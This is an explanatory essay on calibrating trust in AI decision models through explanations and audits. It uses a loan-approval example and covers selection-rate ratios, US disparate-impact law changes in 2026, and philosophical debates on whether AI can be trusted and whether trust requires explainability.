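# Calibrating trust in AI models through explanations and audits

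## The basic terms and a loan example

Banks, employers and hospitals use AI models to help make decisions about people. A model takes in facts about a case, such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns a prediction or recommendation, which a person may follow or overrule. Models make mistakes, and their users can seldom check every output, so they have to judge how far to rely on the model. The people affected by the decisions face much the same question. Developers often offer explanations of what drives a model's outputs to help people make that judgement. The main alternative is an audit, in which somebody tests how the model behaves.

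### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean several things that researchers distinguish. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Reliance is behaviour. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because the model recommended refusal has relied on the model, whatever the officer thinks of it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system deserve trust for a given task. A model can have those properties without anyone trusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also distinguishes the attitude from the property, and adds that most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what.

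Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness. Appropriate reliance is the corresponding behaviour of following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. More trust is not always better. Suppose a model gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer who checks its outputs catches 10 of the 20 errors without overruling any correct advice. If a redesigned screen persuades the officer to trust the model more and accept every recommendation, wrong decisions double from 10 to 20.

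This way of setting the goal comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying too much on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), tied both failures to trust that does not match what the system can do. In one of their examples of too much trust, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The review's first advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Lee and See also say that a simpler and less capable system may sometimes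 be better, if people can tell when to depend on it.

Trust affects reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An officer may trust a model but have no time to consult it, while a colleague may distrust the same model but follow it because the bank insists. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Trust can also be too general. If a model predicts defaults well for car loans but poorly for mortgages, an officer with a single opinion of the model will misjudge it on at least one of them.

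Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, applied the distinction to machine learning and used it to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan. In that experiment, people tried to spot deception with help from a model that was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone. Showing participants the model's predictions, its accuracy or various explanations made them accept its answers more often, and their decisions improved. But they also accepted more of its wrong answers. When a model is this much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, so the improvement isn't evidence that they had learned to tell good advice from bad.

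Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, rather than something like a photograph or a polished interface. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. A loan officer who trusts a model because of its polished interface might, by luck, trust it about as much as it deserves, but would trust it just as much if it got worse.

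### A loan model and three kinds of explanation

In this example, a bank uses a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Each of the model's three inputs adds points to a score or subtracts them. The points for one applicant are as follows.

| Input | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Income | +1.2 |
| Debt | −0.8 |
| College attended | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.2 |

The model turns the score *s* into a probability of repayment with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which gives 50% for a score of zero, more for a positive score and less for a negative one. This applicant's score of −0.2 gives about 45%. The bank approves applicants at 50% or above, so it refuses the loan. Without the college term, the score would be 0.4 and the probability about 60%, so the bank would approve it.

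The table is already a feature-based explanation, which lists the inputs to one output and how much each raised or lowered it. This model's score is a sum, so the contributions can be read off directly, but for most modern models they have to be estimated. The contributions here are in points of score, not percentage points, so the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. Losing 0.6 points lowers this applicant's probability by about 15 percentage points, but it would lower the probability for an applicant with a score of 3.6 only from about 97% to 95%.

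A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome, such as "with $5,000 more income you would have been approved." Suppose the model adds 0.04 points for every $1,000 of income. Then another $5,000 adds 0.2, which raises the applicant's total to zero, the threshold for approval. An applicant can act on a sentence like that more easily than on a table of points. But the explanation is selective, because several counterfactuals are usually true at once. This applicant would also have got the loan if they had attended a college for which the model deducts no points, and whoever designs the explanation decides which of the two statements the applicant reads.

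*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework developed partly through sessions with 32 laypeople, includes both of these among twelve forms of explanation that need no technical knowledge. Others are similar past cases, decision rules, and information about how well the model performs. The last of these overlaps with what an audit produces, and *EUCA* accordingly defines explainable AI broadly enough to include background facts about a model as well as accounts of its decisions.

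Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can explain a recommendation in a third way, through written reasoning. Given the applicant's file, a language model can write a paragraph saying that the debts are high for the income and that the bank should refuse the loan. The entries in the table add up to the score that decided the case, but the paragraph is more text generated by the model, and it may not describe the computation behind the recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it names what the model actually used, and written reasoning can read like a careful loan officer's memo without being faithful.

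Even a faithful explanation can leave the officer unaware of a problem. Suppose the college in the table is a women's college. The model has no input for gender, and the entry "college, −0.6" accurately reports what the model used, but an officer might take it for a comment on the college's academic standing. Gender is a sensitive attribute, a characteristic on which decisions should usually not depend. The college is a proxy feature, an input that is not itself sensitive but is correlated with a sensitive attribute. To notice the problem, the officer has to know that it is a women's college, which the explanation does not include.

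Knowing it would still leave much unanswered. One woman lost 0.6 points because of her college, but women who studied elsewhere did not, and her file doesn't show how the bank treats women as a group.

### Audits and the selection-rate ratio

An audit is a planned test of a model against stated requirements, by its developer or an outsider. For the bank, one requirement might be that approval rates for women and men should not differ too much. The auditor can check this without looking inside the model, by running it on a large set of applications and using separate records of each applicant's gender to count approvals for women and men.

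Lee and See distinguish between trust based on a system's performance (what it does and how reliably) and trust based on its process (how it works). Audits mostly supply information about performance, while explanations offer information about process. The methods also usually differ in scope, as the explanations above concern one applicant and the audit concerns a whole set of them. An audit can therefore reveal a pattern that no single explanation contains, but an officer reviewing one file learns little from it about whether that refusal is a mistake.

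If the audit finds that the model approves 40% of women and 60% of men, the selection-rate ratio for women is 40/60, or 0.67. The ratio is a group's approval rate divided by the approval rate of the most-approved group. It does not identify the cause of the gap. The college input might account for the whole gap, or for very little if the women who applied also had lower incomes or larger debts.

People who compute this ratio usually compare it with 0.8, a threshold from US employment law. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's model, at 0.67, is well below the threshold. The comparison is crude, though, because a bank that approved every man and 80% of women would have a ratio of exactly 0.8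 and meet the threshold, with the same gap of 20 percentage points.

Raghavan and Kim trace the history of the four-fifths rule in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* and find that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at. It has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though developers sometimes treat it as one. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. Whether the ratio falls above or below 0.8 does not settle a case in court. Once there is statistical evidence of a disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that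 would serve as well.

Sample size is the plainest weakness of the ratio. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, which again gives 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have counted against it for its treatment of men. Courts therefore turn to significance tests such as Fisher's exact test, which asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the bank's 40% and 60%, the answer is less than 1% of the time with 100 applicants of each sex, and about two times in three with ten of each. (Raghavan and Kim's larger firm, with its narrower gap, comes out at about 14%, which misses the cutoffs that courts conventionally use.)

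The rule's legal standing changed in 2026. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions within the US Justice Department, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The opinion was directed at liability for disparate impact, which arises when a practice disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended. The Justice Department, which had helped issue the Guidelines in 1978, said they had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to go further and rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised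 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Title VII remains in force, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) advises employers that they can still face disparate-impact claims under it and under state and local laws.

The Guidelines cover employment, so a lender with a ratio of 0.67 would not have breached them in any year. Credit is covered by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the regulation implementing it included an "effects test" for disparate impact from 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. NCLC objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change goes against some 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig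 says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

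## What trusting an AI system could mean

A loan officer who has used the bank's model for a year now accepts its recommendations without reading the files. Whether the officer trusts the model too much depends on what trust means. If trust is an expectation that the model will be right, the bank can compare that expectation with the model's error rate. If it is a settled habit of not checking, the bank has to find out which errors checking would still catch. If it means counting on someone's goodwill, the officer has mistaken the model for something that can have goodwill, whatever its error rate. The appropriate level of trust is judged differently under each account, so anyone who wants to calibrate trust has to choose one first.

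### Reliance plus an extra factor

Philosophers mostly begin with trust between people, which they commonly define as reliance plus an extra factor. Relying on something means planning on it happening, which people can do even when they have doubts. People rely on alarm clocks as well as friends, so the extra factor has to explain how trusting a friend differs from relying on an alarm clock.

In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by whether betrayal or only disappointment would be a fitting response to failure, a test that most later accounts are meant to pass. It is fitting to feel disappointed when an alarm clock fails, but betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Baier's best-known example, which Viehoff (2023) discusses in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, concerns the people of Königsberg, who supposedly relied on Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time every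 day. If Kant had stayed at home one afternoon, he would have inconvenienced them without betraying them, so they relied on him but did not trust him. A loan officer may well feel betrayed when a model recommends a run of bad loans, but this doesn't show that a model can betray anyone, because the test concerns which feeling would be fitting, not which one people have.

For Baier, and for Karen Jones in her early work, the extra factor is goodwill. People who trust a friend count on the friend to act out of care for them, so a failure can hurt as a betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. People trust strangers without assuming that they mean well. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill but does not trust the victim. Jones eventually gave up the account because she could find no satisfactory meaning for "goodwill". Defining it as friendly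 feeling was too narrow, and a broader definition included any positive motive.

Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness by self-interest instead. On his "encapsulated interest" account, trustworthy people want their relationship with the person who trusts them to continue, so they treat that person's interests as part of their own. This suits dealings between people who know little about each other's characters. But it seems to count some merely reliable people as trustworthy. The encyclopedia's example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well so that he can keep them around to daydream about. The women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

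Katherine Hawley leaves motives out of her account of trust. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, for whatever reason. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but decline to rely on their meeting it. Without a commitment, neither attitude makes sense. In one of Hawley's examples, a man comes to rely on his partner to cook dinner every night. The partner never took on that commitment, so the man has no grounds for feeling betrayed when there is no dinner. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample in which an enlisted sailor, whose ship had sunk, trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept their commitment, and the sailor felt betrayed.

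On Baier's and Hardin's accounts, the officer cannot trust the loan model, because it has no goodwill and no stake in their relationship. Hawley's account comes closer to allowing trust, since it requires no motive and the firm that supplied the model may have promised something about how the model will perform.

### Trust as not questioning and not monitoring

Some recent accounts hold that what trust adds to reliance lies in the person who trusts. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as reliance with an "unquestioning attitude". Someone who trusts a rope immediately accepts that it will hold and tends to dismiss the question of whether it will. People can take this attitude to colleagues, phones or the ground under their feet. Nguyen calls it trust because it lets people do more than they could if they kept re-examining everything they depended on. On this account, distrust is persistent questioning,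 and a person can keep questioning something even while relying on it for lack of an alternative.

Nguyen's account has to address betrayal, since ropes do not betray anyone. Viehoff defends the account by arguing that not every breach of trust between people counts as betrayal (a student who misses an online office hour causes only annoyance), while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels more than disappointment. On this view, the cases share the shock of a sudden reversal, and that may be all the concept of trust requires. Baier would presumably answer that someone can be shocked without having a grievance.

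Ferrario, Loi and Viganò call a less demanding notion simple trust. A person has simple trust in a system if they are willing to rely on it for some goal and plan to do so without seeking further information about whether it can achieve that goal. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, illustrate this with a physician who uses a system that recommends treatments. The physician tracks the system's performance at first, stops after enough good results, and from then on trusts it. Simple trust is a fact about the physician and implies nothing about the system's quality. A fuller form of trust adds the belief that the system is trustworthy.

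Simple trust may not require Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. An officer with a heavy workload might plan to use the loan model without checking it and still have doubts about it. That plan may be enough for simple trust, but an officer who takes the doubts seriously lacks the unquestioning attitude.

Durán and Pozzi ask why mere reliance should need constant monitoring, when people rely on many things without updating their beliefs about them. Both accounts also have counterintuitive implications for trust between people. On these accounts, the citizens of Königsberg would have come to trust Kant just by ceasing to notice whether he was on time. And according to Gordon, whom Viehoff cites, people sometimes trust someone while still monitoring them. So these accounts may not capture trust in general, but they do describe a condition that matters in a bank, where a person has stopped monitoring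 what they rely on.

### Trust in a contract, and when it is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Hawley's idea of commitment to machines. They start from the user's vulnerability, because someone who sees no risk has no occasion for trust. A loan officer who accepts a credit score risks the applicant defaulting, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. Trusting the model means anticipating, despite the risk, that it will keep a "contract", which is any stated or implied requirement that people expect it to meet. A contract may concern accuracy, privacy, security or discrimination. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it.

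On this account, "the officer trusts the model" is incomplete. The officer may be right to trust it to predict repayment but wrong to trust it to treat women and men alike. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want people to state the contract explicitly before they discuss whether trust is appropriate.

Even trust in a model's accuracy requires more than a single accuracy figure. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that users need a way to tell the model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. They compare a model that guesses at random with one that is also right only half the time, but in a pattern. Suppose the loan model is right about 90 of 100 salaried applicants and 10 of 100 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. But an officer who knows the pattern can follow its advice on salaried applicants, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90%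 of the time.

The causal definition of warranted trust and the example of the polished interface are also theirs. Trust is warranted, by this definition, only if changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. A good interface and an accurate model tend to go together, because a developer with a large budget can afford both. An officer who trusts the model because of its interface may therefore never feel let down, even though the trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also distinguishes warranted from appropriate trust, and suggests that warranted trust is mostly appropriate but not all appropriate trust is warranted.

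The definition suggests an experiment in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Suppose the bank replaces a model that is right on 80 of 100 applications with one that is right on 60, without changing the screen. If the officers' average trust falls from 85 to 65 on a 100-point scale, much of their trust depended on how well the model worked, whereas a fall to 84 would mean that almost none of it did.

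The experiment shows whether trust changes, but not whether it was at the right level. Officers who went from 95 to 75 would show the same 20-point drop and might trust both models too much. The result also depends on what the officers can see. Loans take months or years to go bad, so a week after the switch even a careful officer might have had no sign that anything had changed. The bank would have to decide how much time and feedback to allow, and different choices could give different results. Measuring trust or reliance is a further problem. Expertise offers limited protection against unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists were susceptible to it.

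On this account, trust can be warranted because the user understands how the model reasons and finds the reasoning acceptable, or because the user sees that the model does well in a test that resembles real use. A separate question is whether a good record can justify trust by itself, as reliabilists hold, or only with an explanation.

Jacovi and colleagues limit their account of trust to systems that users see as having something like intent. In their terms, an officer who regards the bank's three-input model as a calculator would rely on it rather than trust it.

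### The dispute over whether anyone can trust AI

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Ryan (2020) develops this objection in *In AI We Trust*. He takes trust to involve confidence in someone, belief in their competence, vulnerability to their actions, the possibility of betrayal, and a suitable motive on their part. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. But it cannot betray them, because it is not a moral agent, and it has neither goodwill nor a normative commitment to them. Some theories count any rational prediction of good performance as trust, which would allow for trust in AI, but Ryan argues that these theories describe reliance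 rather than trust.

He illustrates the point with a story of Tavani's about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani, whose wife needs to get to hospital urgently, orders the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no choice.

Ryan and Al also object to calling AI trustworthy because they think it draws responsibility away from the companies that build and use the systems. Al adds that trusting a person can motivate them to live up to that trust, an effect it doesn't have on a model.

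If people can't trust the model, they may still trust the people behind it. Sutrop argues that talk of trust in AI can only mean this, and Ryan says much the same of eBay, whose users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company and its staff. On this view, people trust those who can make promises, apologise or pay compensation. Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do, so a bad outcome need not be a breach of trust by any of them. Ryan partly answers this by arguing that a carmaker remains responsible for a crash caused by its car's software, even if the software acted in ways its designers did not plan. His argument addresses who is responsible for the harm, but not whether the designers breached anyone's trust.

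Nickel's discretionary account tries to cover both the system and its makers. On this account, trusting an entity means giving it discretion over something of value and expecting that it will, and should, serve its purpose. A physician gives a system this kind of discretion by letting it estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The physician has expectations of the system, but its designers have the moral obligation to make it work. Viehoff is not sure the expectations and the obligation can be separated this way, because if a failure justifies anger at the engineer, the engineer seems to be the one the physician trusted.

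Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they deny that it requires a human psychology. They derive an AI system's obligations from its functions, much as a heart should pump blood because that is its function, although it has no motives. Artefacts have a design function, which comes from the designer's intentions, and often an "etiological" function, which comes from the past successes that explain why people keep making things of that type. When the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. A badly designed cancer detector that can't recognise the simplest tumours therefore fails at what cancer detectors are for, even if it works exactly as its designers planned. A commitment account based on design has trouble explaining this failure.

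Carter and Nyrup raised the case of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and would then seem to count as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories. The reply is consistent, but it makes trustworthiness depend heavily on which function the system is taken to have. If the function of credit models is to predict repayment, because that is why lenders keep using them, then a model that predicts well is trustworthy at its job even if it gives lower scores to applicants from a women's college. Its treatment of women would count against it only if fairness were also part of its function. Kelp and Simion do think that a credit model's function carries one obligation beyond accuracy,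 to be explainable, because applicants need to know how to improve their scores.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, include the ethical requirements in their concept of trust in AI from the start. They treat trust in AI and trust in people as separate concepts with a shared core. In both, reliability is necessary but not enough, and trust gives a vulnerable person some assurance beyond a good record. That assurance comes from motives and moral obligations in the case of people, and from properties such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy in the case of AI. They mention algorithms for detecting skin cancer that match or outperform doctors in tests, and others that perform markedly worse on dark skin. On this view, Metzinger's objection fails because it applies the standard for people to machines. A critic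 could accept all the requirements and still prefer to call the result "reliable and fair AI". Zanotti and colleagues answer that "reliance" doesn't convey risk and vulnerability. This is not very persuasive, because an officer who merely relies on a model also stands to lose if it is wrong.

A few philosophers credit AI with a minimal kind of agency. Starke and colleagues give the example of the Berlin key, which can't be removed from the lock until the door is locked and so helps make people lock up. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations that go with trust.

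Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept would be most useful, and finds no clear winner as long as everyone knows which one they are using. People may mix them, calling a model trustworthy because it performs well and then half-expecting it to care. Viehoff takes this risk seriously but thinks critics overlook a drawback of their own position. If nobody can trust a model, nobody can distrust it either, and people can only decide not to rely on it. A loan applicant can't even do that, because the bank decides whether to rely on the model. Distrust at least lets the applicant express suspicion or anger, and it may press developers to do better. Ryan could reply that the applicant is free to distrust the bank. Viehoff admits that the argument depends partly on how people would use the words, which is hard to predict.

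### The accounts applied to the loan model

Suppose the bank's model was right on 80 of 100 applications when the officer stopped checking and is now right on 65. It still approves 40% of women and 60% of men. The accounts of trust differ on what would make the officer's trust misplaced and what evidence could correct it.

| What trust is | When it is misplaced | Evidence that would correct it |
|---|---|---|
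| Counting on goodwill (Baier) | Always, if its object is the model | Learning what a model is; its results don't matter |
| Counting on encapsulated interest (Hardin) | When the supplier profits whether or not the model works | The supplier's incentives, such as who pays for bad loans |
| Belief in a commitment (Hawley) | When the supplier promised nothing or won't keep its promise | The supplier's promises, set against results |
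| Not questioning or monitoring (Nguyen; Ferrario and colleagues) | When checks would catch errors worth catching | Checks by someone other than the officer |
| Belief that the model will keep a contract (Jacovi and colleagues) | When the model can't meet the stated requirement | A test of that requirement |
| Giving discretion (Nickel) | When the model doesn't serve the purpose it was given | Results for that purpose, and how the developers tested it |
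| Trust that matches function (Simion and Kelp) | When the model is not disposed to do what credit models are for | Repayment records; approval rates only if fairness is part of the function |
| Reliance on a reliable and ethical system (Zanotti and colleagues) | When the model is inaccurate, unfair or needlessly opaque | Error rates and approval rates, by group |

The contractual account is the most practical of these for calibrating trust. It requires the bank to state what it expects of the model, and each expectation can then be judged on its own evidence. The fall from 80 to 65 counts against trust in the model's accuracy. If the bank has made even-handedness a requirement, the gap between women and men counts against trust in that. Someone who agrees with Ryan can use the same method but describe the attitude as confidence in the model's reliability. The officer's mistakes and their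 remedies would be the same, though the two sides would disagree about whom the officer could accuse of betrayal.

If trust means not checking, as some accounts hold, an officer who trusts the model no longer reads the files and will not notice if the model gets worse. Evidence of a decline has to come from someone who still reads them.

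## Whether justified trust needs explanations

Whoever takes over the checking can examine how the loan model works or how its recommendations turned out. Supporters of transparency think trust in a model has to rest on some insight into how it works. Reliabilists think good evidence that it works can be enough, even if nobody can explain how.

No one has to choose with the bank's three-input model, because its table of points shows the whole calculation. The dispute is about models such as large neural networks. They carry out too many small calculations for anyone to follow, and the individual calculations have no obvious meaning. Philosophers call these models opaque.

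### The case for transparency

Part of the case is moral, because how someone reaches a morally important decision matters as well as whether it is correct. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that classified people as criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. A judge who sent someone to prison because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's right to due process, however accurate the network was.

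Buijsman (2026) collects several arguments of this kind in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to stand up for their interests, both when they plan how to get something from an institution and when they challenge a mistake. Chan argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis in order to respect the patient's dignity and autonomy. On either view, a bank that refuses an applicant owes her a reason, even if giving one would not change the result.

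These arguments concern what institutions owe people. They don't settle whether the loan officer has good grounds for believing the model, since a bank could owe an applicant a reason even if everyone agreed that its model was accurate. Buijsman separates the two questions and doesn't claim that believing an output requires an explanation.

Transparency might also supply evidence. Durán and Pozzi describe a tool by Datta, Sen and Zick that measures how much each input influenced an output. One of its test cases was "Mr X", a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a model had classified as having a low income despite $14,000 in capital gains. The classification was surprising because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. The tool attributed it mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, rather than to his ethnicity or country of origin, which someone might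 have suspected.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that anyone who accepts such a report is trusting the tool that produced it. The tool might ignore important variables or misdescribe the model. Checking it would take another tool, which would need checking in turn. If people stop checking at some point and accept a tool as reliable, they need a reason to think it is, and transparency was supposed to supply that reason.

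Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that the regress can stop early, because some explanations describe behaviour that anyone can test on the model. If the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more income, the bank can change that input and rerun the model to check. This confirms only one fact about the model, though, and Buijsman concedes that existing tools don't make opaque models transparent.

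Durán and Pozzi have another objection, which doesn't depend on the regress. A tool might correctly report that a network classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, but the classification could still be wrong. To judge it, a doctor has to know how well size and asymmetry indicate melanoma, and that knowledge comes from studies of patients.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine often manages without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Confidence in plausible theories has sometimes led doctors to harmful treatments. Buijsman answers that doctors can still explain why they prescribe a drug, by pointing to clinical trials or to patients with similar symptoms. The distinction is fair, but it also supports London's argument,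 because the doctor's reasons are themselves records of what worked.

### Computational reliabilism

In epistemology, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Durán and Formanek adapted the idea to computer simulations in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. On this view, a physician can be justified in believing an opaque system's output because a reliable algorithm produced it.

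"Reliable" means more here than a high score on a test. Durán (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that people have specified, coded, used and maintained with the help of "reliability indicators". Durán and Pozzi sort these into three groups:

- Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, the quality of the data, and whether the methods used to validate the system suit its purpose.
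- Scientific practice concerns how the system and its data draw on established theories and findings.
- Social scrutiny includes debate, replication and independent testing by other experts and by regulators.

Their example of scrutiny is the drug baricitinib, which the company BenevolentAI used machine learning to identify as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the proposal agreed to be cautious with those patients. The debate gave doctors better grounds for deciding when to use the drug, without anyone having to examine the model's inner workings.

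The requirement to fit established knowledge can exclude a model that tests well. As Buijsman reads the theory, the network that classified faces would fail this requirement, because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality. Durán and Pozzi call the same network reliable but say that people can't trust its outputs. On Buijsman's reading, computational reliabilism needs a little transparency, because experts have to know at least what information a model uses before they can say whether it makes sense.

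The theory's main difficulties come from its tolerance of occasional errors. Durán and Pozzi imagine a generally accurate system that tells one cancer patient that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but it isn't clear that physicians are entitled to keep relying on it as before. They also worry about what they call the "tyranny of the few", where researchers, who seldom have every relevant indicator, can give too much weight to the few they have.

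A model with high average accuracy can also be wrong much more often for one group than for others. Suppose a loan model is right about 96% of the 950 applicants with long credit histories and 40% of the 50 with short ones. It is right about 93% of all applicants, but it does worse than a coin toss for the smaller group. Krishnan, whose arguments Buijsman discusses in both works, points out that people can find such biases by comparing outcomes, without explaining the model. That works if someone has recorded which group each applicant belongs to and thinks to compare them.

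Unusual individuals are harder to deal with. Software can flag an application as unlike those in the training data, but Buijsman argues that a flag doesn't show whether the model handled the case sensibly or absurdly, whereas an explanation might.

Conditions can also change. A record built up while interest rates were low may be a poor guide to who will repay after rates double. Some failures come from situations nobody thought to test, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. A reliabilist can reply that maintaining a system includes retesting it. For loans, however, the new results are incomplete because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

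Buijsman's newer paper also challenges reliabilists by their own standard, the quality of outcomes. An accurate model doesn't guarantee that a bank makes good decisions, because officers may ignore its good advice and follow its bad advice, as people in experiments often do. Applicants also find it hard to correct faulty reasoning that they can't see. Buijsman concludes that people need to be able to explain the final decision. An opaque model may support an officer who decides on grounds that the officer can state, but it shouldn't in effect make the decision for the officer to approve. He concedes that the argument from outcomes would give no reason to reject an opaque model that led to better results overall despite these problems.

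### Baron's argument and the replies

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, approaches the question through the different things that trust can mean. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some kinds of trust depend on why the trusted party acts, and for these it is plausible that explainability is necessary.
2. These kinds of trust are not appropriate for AI.
3. Other kinds of trust are appropriate for AI.
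4. These other kinds do not require explainability.
5. So explainability is not necessary for the kinds of trust in AI that matter.

Baron defends the premises in a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). Someone who trusts a friend to look after a cat may be counting on the friend's goodwill or sense of obligation. That is reasonable only if they understand something about why the friend acts, which supports the first premise. Like Ryan, Baron thinks that AI systems lack goodwill, so trusting them in this way is a mistake. That leaves trust as an unquestioning attitude or as giving a system discretion.

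The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. People can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy across different countries and conditions by comparing its outputs with the diseases that patients turn out to have, without looking inside the system. Baron then imagines someone in a field finding an alien device that recommends recipes. If it keeps suggesting meals that the finder likes, the finder can reasonably rely on it, even if explaining it were impossible in principle. A good record would also make it reasonable to stop questioning the device. Baron accepts that explanations make people more willing to rely on things, but this doesn't show that explanations are necessary.

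The alien device is an unusually favourable case because its finder can taste every recipe within the hour, and a bad one only ruins a meal. A bank learns slowly whether its loans were good, and bad recommendations harm applicants as well as the bank. A sound record is therefore much harder to get for a loan model than for the device, though this doesn't refute the fourth premise.

A critic could also look for a kind of trust that suits AI and does need explanations. Zanotti and colleagues' account is a candidate, because it includes transparency among the properties that make an AI system trustworthy. Baron would have to explain why transparency is a requirement of good policy and not of trust. In the interview he is sympathetic to the policy, suggesting that a society that insisted on understanding the systems it relied on might be morally healthier, though less efficient.

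Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Ning Fan replied in 2025 that the opacity of such systems makes them inappropriate objects of trust. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson 2025) defends Baron's claim and argues that the case for it is stronger than Fan holds. The disagreement is partly about what a good record is evidence of. Enough successes can establish that a system is trustworthy if that only means it performs well, but they can't make up for opacity if trustworthiness also requires being open to explanation. A supporter of Fan would have to show why it requires that.

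### Whether anyone can check the explanations

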